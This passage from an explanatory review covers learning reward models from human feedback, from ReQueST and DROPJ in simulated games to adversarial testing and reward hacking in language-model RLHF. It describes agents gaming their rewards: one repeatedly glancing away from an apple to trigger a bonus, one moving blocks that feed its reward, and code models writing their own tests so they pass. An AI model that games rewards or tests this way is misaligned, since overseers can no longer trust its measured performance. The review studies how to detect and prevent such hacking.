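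A reduction of this size is good evidence that ReQueST can move most of the dangerous learning out of the real environment. However, the count of unsafe events is incomplete. The researchers chose the reward model's settings by comparing agents' performance in the real arena, and the count excludes any falls in those trials or in the tuning of R2D2. They acknowledge that nobody could choose settings this way in a real-world application. R2D2 is also a weak baseline for safety, because it learns to avoid unsafe events only by incurring a penalty for them. A method that learns a safety constraint from people would have been a harder test, and Rahtz and colleagues say that such a comparison would be invaluable.

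They also checked whether the contractors' accidents had been useful. They deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. The deployed agent was about as safe as before.

This partly answers Shah's objection that a model trained on safe demonstrations would give the user nothing unsafe to label. The contractors still had something to mark down because their instructions covered coming close to the edge as well as falling off it. That works when people can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give a counterexample, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest recording a robot that drops plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises. Even then, the method depends on people recognising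 danger, and a capable AI system might find ways to tamper that nobody can recognise.

### The agent that moved the blocks

In the dangerous-blocks version, R2D2 barely learned to collect apples. It pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward at the maximum until the episode ended. Eating an apple could not raise the reward further, so the agent could no longer learn the task. Only ReQueST's agent managed the task at all, although it had more safety violations than in the cliff-edge version because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

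The set-up explains part of this contrast. ReQueST's agent gets a reward that a network computes from predicted frames, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, whereas R2D2 gained a great deal and had no separate penalty for touching them. The result shows that an agent may tamper with its reward signal if it can reach the mechanism, but leaves open whether ReQueST's agent would tamper with its own reward model if it could.

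### Why three labels were not enough

Rahtz and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with the original labels. A step was "good" if the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" if it was near a hazard, and "neutral" otherwise. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently.

The main problem was a shortage of good examples. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had to learn the goal from 2% of the clips. With sketches, any clip where the agent moves towards an apple is informative. In Car Racing, the car earns "good" for every new patch of road, which is probably why the same three labels worked better there.

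A drawback of sketching is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as progress. Distance to the nearest apple is an easy choice, but Rahtz and colleagues found a single curve awkward for tasks with several stages, because the person must either start again at each stage or remember everything that has happened in the episode.

### Did the 200 built clips help?

None of the published tests compares a reward model trained on all 700 clips with one trained on 700 random clips, so it is unclear what the synthesised clips added. The researchers trained reward models on different fractions of their sketches, but each fraction mixed random and synthesised clips. Performance levelled off at about 250 sketches, which could mean that the synthesised clips contributed little or that some other part of the system limited the agent.

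The most likely bottleneck is the dynamics model. In its predictions, apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. This confused both the agent and the people sketching its behaviour. In one test, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. The researchers found that one of the plans it had rejected led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

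The deployed agent also found a way to hack its reward. It walked up to an apple, turned away sharply so the apple left its view, then looked back and repeated this. Each time, the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then dropped below 0.1, which triggered the bonus of 100 without the agent eating anything.

The clips built for high reward could not have revealed this, because the search maximised only the reward network's prediction, while the deployed agent planned with the prediction plus the bonus. The network's predictions may even have been correct at every step, since the instructions were to draw a high value near an apple and 0 once it was out of sight. ReQueST can reveal reward hacking before deployment only if it builds its queries with the same reward that the agent will maximise.

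Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check the finished agent by running whole episodes inside the learned simulator, but the simulator was not coherent or accurate enough. The error on held-out sketches was not much help either, because it correlated poorly with the agent's performance. One reason is that the sketched clips did not necessarily cover the states the agent would visit.

The human data needed checking too, because some contractors spent parts of their recordings standing idle or walking in a straight line. During one round of feedback, contractors also reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged. To find bad sketches, the researchers trained a small reward model, looked at the sketches it fitted worst, corrected the errors and repeated the process. The ten hours of sketching presumably exclude this work.

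### Letting the user drive

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST makes its user wait through a slow search for clips before each round of questions. They make the same complaint about MoP-RL, which gets its clips from a planner.

Their alternative, DROPJ, has a person make the clips. It learns a simulator from recordings, as ReQueST does, and then a person plays the game inside the simulator with the arrow keys. The player is meant to explore widely and do dangerous things on purpose, which is harmless in the simulator. The program cuts the play into short clips and draws random pairs, and someone judges which clip in each pair is better and whether either is unsafe. The deployed agent plans with the learned simulator and reward model, as in ReQueST.

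Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this on Car Racing. To train the simulator, they drove 600 episodes of the real game themselves, making some mistakes on purpose. One person gave most of the answers, and a second repeated part of the work. CRED's user study had 25 participants, but they did not judge images from a learned model.

To see how the source of the clips matters, the researchers ran ReQueST with a real user and compared it with a version of their own method that used the same three labels. The table also includes two versions with comparison queries, and gives the human and computing time spent on each method's best reward model.

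| Source of clips | Type of answer | Making the clips | Answering | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (ReQueST) | Labels | 242 minutes | 102 minutes | 3,675 |
| A person driving | Labels | 5 minutes | 61 minutes | 2,205 |
| A person driving | Comparisons, ties allowed | 5 minutes | 62 minutes | 500 |
| A person driving | Comparisons with safety questions (DROPJ) | 5 minutes | 66 minutes | 500 |

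ReQueST took more than three minutes to build each 50-step clip, and its best reward model used 75 clips. The person drove ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. Judged by return alone, ReQueST's best model used 45 clips, which still took 145 minutes to compute.

A user doesn't necessarily have to wait for all of this, because the computer can build a large batch of clips overnight if none of them depends on the user's answers to the others. Rahtz and colleagues built their 200 clips with a single version of the reward model. The wait is a bigger problem when the program retrains after every few clips, which is how ReQueST is supposed to find the reward model's latest mistakes.

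### Were the driven clips better?

When the feedback was labels, driven clips led to a higher average return than synthesised ones at every number of labels tested. The difference between the two best models was not quite significant at the 5% level (one-sided p = 0.06), and the cars drove on the grass equally often. An earlier version, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, states in its abstract that making clips this way "significantly improves performance". The later version says in its abstract only that it can improve performance, which fits the evidence better, but its conclusion still calls the improvement significant.

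Each model had ten test trials on random tracks. These show how a trained model's performance varies from track to track, but not how much the result would change if someone repeated the driving, labelling and training. The test also covers only the early part of ReQueST's learning. Reddy and colleagues' simulated user supplied about 25,000 labels in Car Racing, nearly seven times as many as the real user gave here.

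Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the higher return to the greater variety of the driven clips. These clips scored 25.6 on a measure of how much the states within a clip differ from one another, while the synthesised clips scored 14.4. On a map of all the states, the driven clips were spread broadly and the synthesised ones formed tighter clusters, though ReQueST reached a few regions that the driver had missed. The researchers think these are probably rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritise.

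That may be true in Car Racing, but it is a risky assumption for a method meant to prevent accidents. People drive into the dangers they think of, while a $J_+$ query shows whatever the reward model currently overrates, which may be something nobody would think of. DROPJ has no step that checks the behaviour the reward model rates highest before deployment, and neither the return nor the variety score measures what such a check would have found. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training the reward model on driven clips first and then synthesising clips for a round or two.

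### Labels against comparisons

The same experiment compares labels directly with comparison queries, since both versions used clips from a person driving in the same learned simulator. A label took 1.7 seconds on average and a comparison about 7. After 20 minutes of answering, every version with comparisons had a considerably higher return than the version with labels.

Labels probably did worse partly because the simulator's predicted frames were blurry. To tell "good" from "neutral", the user had to know whether the car had reached a new patch of road, but the patches weren't clearly visible, so the user had to guess from clues such as whether the car was accelerating. Choosing the better of two blurry drives is easier than labelling each step of one. The gap might be smaller with a sharper simulator.

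### Giving a reason for the choice

In DROPJ, the user says whether each clip is safe, and gives a preference only if both are. Kazantzidis and colleagues call these reasons *justifications*. They had earlier applied the idea to single actions in *How to train your agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022).

The user's reason changes the target the reward model learns from, which is the probability that the user prefers the first clip. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 1. If both are safe and the user prefers the first, the target is 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model meets a target of 0.75 when the first clip's total reward is higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. It can never quite meet a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The strength of the push is the difference between the predicted probability and the target. For a pair that the model rates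 50/50, the push is 0.5 for a safety answer and 0.25 for an ordinary one.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that the reward model will prioritise safety. The proof shows only that safety answers have a stronger influence while the model is uncertain, and it sets no upper limit on how often the deployed agent will act unsafely.

In the experiment, though, putting more weight on safety worked. In the earlier version of the paper, the agent trained with equal weights had an average return of 2,423 and spent an average of 6.3% of its steps on the grass or kerb. With the heavier weight on safety, the average return was 2,097 and the agent spent essentially no time there. Both differences were statistically significant. The safety-weighted agent slowed down for bends that the other agents sometimes cut. Asking about safety added about half a second to each answer.

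Someone has to choose the weights, as with ReQueST's −10 for a trap, and this is harder when there are several dangers. In a version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues slightly lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. The agent then hit more cars, as expected, but also hit more potholes, because the collisions knocked it into them.

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training as completely safe, with no unsafe states, because the agent learns inside the simulator. They don't count the deliberate mistakes in the recordings that trained the simulator, whereas Rahtz and colleagues counted their contractors' accidents. On a real road, somebody would have to stage those mistakes or find recordings of old ones.

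### Two people, 600 pairs

Two people answered the same 600 DROPJ queries, which gives a rare measurement of how usable clips from a learned simulator are.

| | Both skipped | One skipped | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one clip unsafe | – | 32 | 287 | 6 |
| Both clips safe | – | 6 | 75 | 22 |
| All pairs | 172 | 38 | 362 | 28 |

Of the pairs, 210 (35%) were skipped by at least one of the two people. Some showed things the simulator had hallucinated. Others were hard to judge, such as a pair in which one car left the grass and the other drove onto it. Simulated users would probably have answered nearly all of these pairs. The clips had not been optimised, and people might skip even more pairs of optimised clips, because optimisation could favour strange or borderline cases.

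When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the pairs where both clips were safe. Most disagreements were over debatable cases, such as a car that takes a bend close to the kerb. An agent trained on the second person's answers had a similar return (2,086) and also stayed off the grass.

The low disagreement about safety matters because wrong answers about safety do the most damage. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs where both clips were safe, DROPJ's agent lost some return but hardly touched the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips instead, the agent still avoided the grass with up to about 10% of those answers wrong, but no longer did so beyond 15%.

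## Does the approach work for the reward models of language models?

Text has none of the blurry frames that made Car Racing clips so hard to judge. When a language model answers a prompt, the prompt is the starting state, each *token* (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the whole response is the trajectory. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the approach doesn't need a learned dynamics model. The language model can also write the candidate responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers already train reward models on people's comparisons of two responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the language model to score highly.

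The safety argument for synthesis is weaker for language models, because nobody has to act on an awful response that a chatbot writes during training, and developers can label it afterwards. This changes once the model can run commands or send emails. The coverage argument still holds, because people have compared only a tiny share of the responses a language model could write. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

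ReQueST's gradient ascent cannot be applied directly to text, because text is made of discrete tokens and cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers instead sample many responses and keep the highest-scoring ones, train a language model to write high-scoring responses, or use the reward model to help choose each token.

Simulating the user is harder, because a program can't check whether a reply to a grieving person is kind the way it can check whether a point lies inside a circle. Researchers therefore use another model to answer the queries. It may be a language model instructed to judge, or a *gold reward model*, a reward model whose scores they treat as the true reward.

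### A large reward model in the user's place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model to measure how far one can optimise a learned reward before true quality falls. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of its choices.

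They then optimised against the small models, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They measured how far this moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the true reward under best-of-n follows

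$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, which were smaller for larger reward models. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and is back to zero when $d = 5$. For best-of-n the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 responses, and picking from a larger number makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than a curve drawn afterwards.

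They also calculated how much fresh labels should help. If developers divide the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning and retrain the reward model on new answers before each round, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \ln k$, or $2.3\,\beta d$ for ten rounds. The calculation supports asking for labels repeatedly, as ReQueST does, but they did not test it, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

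*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

How much more data helps was less clear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

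$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. In the simplest version of their theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the possible gain by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well as the square root of that logarithm, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the returns from more comparisons diminish steeply on either curve.

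Aouad and colleagues assume that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Query synthesis is designed to violate this assumption, so we don't yet know how much well-chosen questions would improve on the curve. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences to future work, and Gao and colleagues' experiment doesn't include them either. A gold model is right by definition, so neither experiment could measure the errors that arise when people's answers don't match what they want.

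### Training a language model to fool the reward model

The nearest relative of ReQueST's $J_+$ query for text is a response that a reward model rates highly and a person would not. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write such responses. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second opinion $R_2$. The writer of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

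$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average target score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and the constant $C$ is there to make falling below that average always worse than exceeding it. Suppose $\lambda = 10$. A response that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21.5. A response that scores 3 on both earns −27.

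This search found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation.

The program paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one of above-average score and recorded the ordinary one as preferred, so these training pairs needed no human labels. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs lowered performance, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike.

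A language model trained with the retrained reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with ensembles or with RRM, a method that uses random responses from other prompts as additional bad examples. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the highest true reward rose only slightly, so the benefit was mostly a smaller decline afterwards. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

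Bukharin and colleagues also found a possible reason why ensemble disagreement has so often worked less well than hoped. The correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among adversarial responses, where disagreement was much higher. Disagreement may therefore be poor for ranking typical behaviour but good for finding extreme failures, which are rare in a pool of recorded behaviour.

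### Steering one token at a time

Training a writer is expensive, and Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid some of the cost by searching while the text is being written. To find false positives, their method, REFORM, starts with a language model $\pi^-$ trained on reversed preferences, so that it writes bad responses. At each step the program takes the most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

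$$r(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far. This has the same form as ReQueST's objective, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$ to keep the text readable. The program does the reverse with a well-behaved language model to find good responses that the reward model underrates. The label comes from the writer: if the badly behaved model wrote the response, the program records it as bad.

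REFORM was better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated than random edits or prompting for particular attributes. It was only about as good as those simpler methods at finding bad responses that the model overrated, and overrating bad responses is the error that leads to reward hacking.

A third method, *RewardExplainer* (2026), looks for biases before writing any responses. From 50 response pairs it derived six suspected biases in one reward model. It then rewrote responses to contain them, keeping only pairs in which the preferred response was still better in substance.

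| Method | What generates the responses | Source of the label | Gain after retraining | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A language model trained against two reward models | The ordinary response always wins | Two to three times as many useful training steps | Ordinary reward model; training was also more stable than with ensembles and RRM |
| REFORM | Token-by-token search | Which language model wrote the response | On average, less accuracy lost when responses contain padding, repetition or misspellings | Ordinary reward model and RRM |
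| *RewardExplainer* | Rewrites that add a suspected bias | The original preference, after filtering | Better scores on two bias benchmarks | The same three reward models before retraining |

REFORM added only 4,253 pairs to one dataset of 42,537, while RRM expanded it to 340,296. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test set had 512 pairs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

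### New exploits after retraining

A reward model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. As training went on, the predicted rewards rose while scores on outside benchmarks fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

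Retraining the reward model on the bad habits already discovered did not prevent reward hacking. This is a reason to be cautious about Adv-RM's two rounds, which ended when one kind of attack stopped working.

Their own method, Dynalize, looks for problems throughout training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can write a penalty for one habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks every response for these habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. Late in training, the score on the counselling benchmark was 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 without it, and the score on the writing benchmark was 60.8 with it and 56.0 without. Dynalize is close to Christiano and colleagues' advice to collect feedback while the agent learns, except that language models give the feedback.

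*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the reward model unchanged. One model searches for exploits, another learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity, and suspicious responses then receive less reward during RLHF. When the first model was trained to cheat at code, it also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. If exploits in different areas are related, finding one may help to suppress others.

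Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether such repairs have worked. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the reward model with the heaviest adversarial training had a higher error on held-out data than the original, but a language-model judge still preferred the responses of a model trained with it.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Other researchers keep the responses as they are and choose more carefully which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) prioritises near-ties, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous. This can be reconciled with Bıyık and colleagues' advice to ask easy questions, although the two sound like opposites.

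Suppose the reward has one unknown weight, and two responses differ by $x$ in the feature that it multiplies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down the weight, is

$$p(1-p)\,x^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user picks the first response. If $x = 2$, a pair that splits users 50/50 gives 1.0 and a pair that splits them 90/10 gives 0.36. Two identical responses also split users 50/50, but $x = 0$, so they give nothing. The best near-ties are therefore pairs of very different responses that happen to be about equally good. This measure applies when the program already has a fair estimate of the weight. When it has to tell apart hypotheses as different as the two kinds of passenger, a question that each would answer confidently teaches more. And if people make more mistakes on close pairs than the formula allows, near-ties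 are worth less than it predicts.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects this problem to the classical theory of experimental design and compares eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of response quality and its uncertainty, and uses both to choose each new pair of responses. These methods select from finished responses, so they are closer to choosing from a pool than to ReQueST, although a language model can generate more responses for the pool. They could be combined with adversarial generation, which would supply the rare failures that ordinary sampling misses.

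### Forecasting reward hacking without asking anyone

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) instead simulate the course of a training run. They trained language models on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, a model could get full reward by writing its own test function for its code to pass. They define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the sampled responses exploit the loophole.

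For each problem, SimHack keeps the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack, or neither. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, without writing any code, and then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real reference runs. A rewarded hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for eight unseen training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset evidently varies a lot between runs of the same recipe.

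The researchers also used SimHack to select four orderings of the training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. They had designed the candidate orderings by hand to delay hacking, so the delay isn't due to the simulator alone.

SimHack is useful for deciding how to train and when to stop, but it doesn't replace synthesised queries. Its simulated outcomes are only category labels, so a user has nothing to judge, and no answer changes the reward. Unlike a $J_+$ query, it also needs a detector for the hack and reference runs in which hacking has already occurred.

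### When the judge makes the same mistake

Most of this work replaces the user's answer with a rule or another model's judgment. If the replacement overrates the same responses as the reward model, retraining can't correct the error. The response that scored 3 on both models shows that Adv-RM even avoids such cases. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that every reward model overrates.

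They also collected the most direct evidence on whether model judges detect adversarial responses. The table gives the share of Adv-RM's attacks that each judge confirmed. A judge confirmed an attack if it preferred the ordinary response when the reward model had preferred the adversarial one.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
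| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The people judged about 50 pairs per attack and the models judged 128, so these figures compare overall rates, not agreement on individual pairs. A model's verdict also counted only if it stayed the same when the responses were swapped, which may explain part of the 24%. But Llama 405B did badly on the only reward model in the table from its own family, which is consistent with the two sharing errors. If it had supplied the labels for that reward model, most of the corrections that people supported would have been lost.

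Model judges can also err in the other direction. When attacks on Skywork replaced words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of them, while people confirmed only 20%.

The human judgements are also a check on Adv-RM's automatic labels. People did not confirm 17% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron or 21% of those on Nemotron 340B. If the training pairs are similar to these attacks, people might not confirm roughly one automatic label in five or six, though some of those pairs may be ties.

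Evidence is mixed on how well language models match human judgements of agents that cheat at tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and human judges disagreed on at most two of 40 cases for each model tested. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, people checked mostly difficult cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each matched the human verdict on 19 of 25. The two models agreed on 23 cases and matched the human verdict on 18 of those, which implies that they shared five of the six errors each made. The sample is small and deliberately hard, but it suggests that a second model is a weak check on the first.

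People are not a perfect standard either. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses, even with shared, calibrated criteria. But people are at least less likely to share a reward model's preference for gibberish. Bukharin and colleagues considered it too expensive and difficult to have people find the cases where they disagree with a reward model, but checking cases a program has already found should be much cheaper. At one minute per pair, a person could label Adv-RM's 1,000 training pairs in about 17 hours. Pathmanathan and Huang note that their method could use human labels in the same way.
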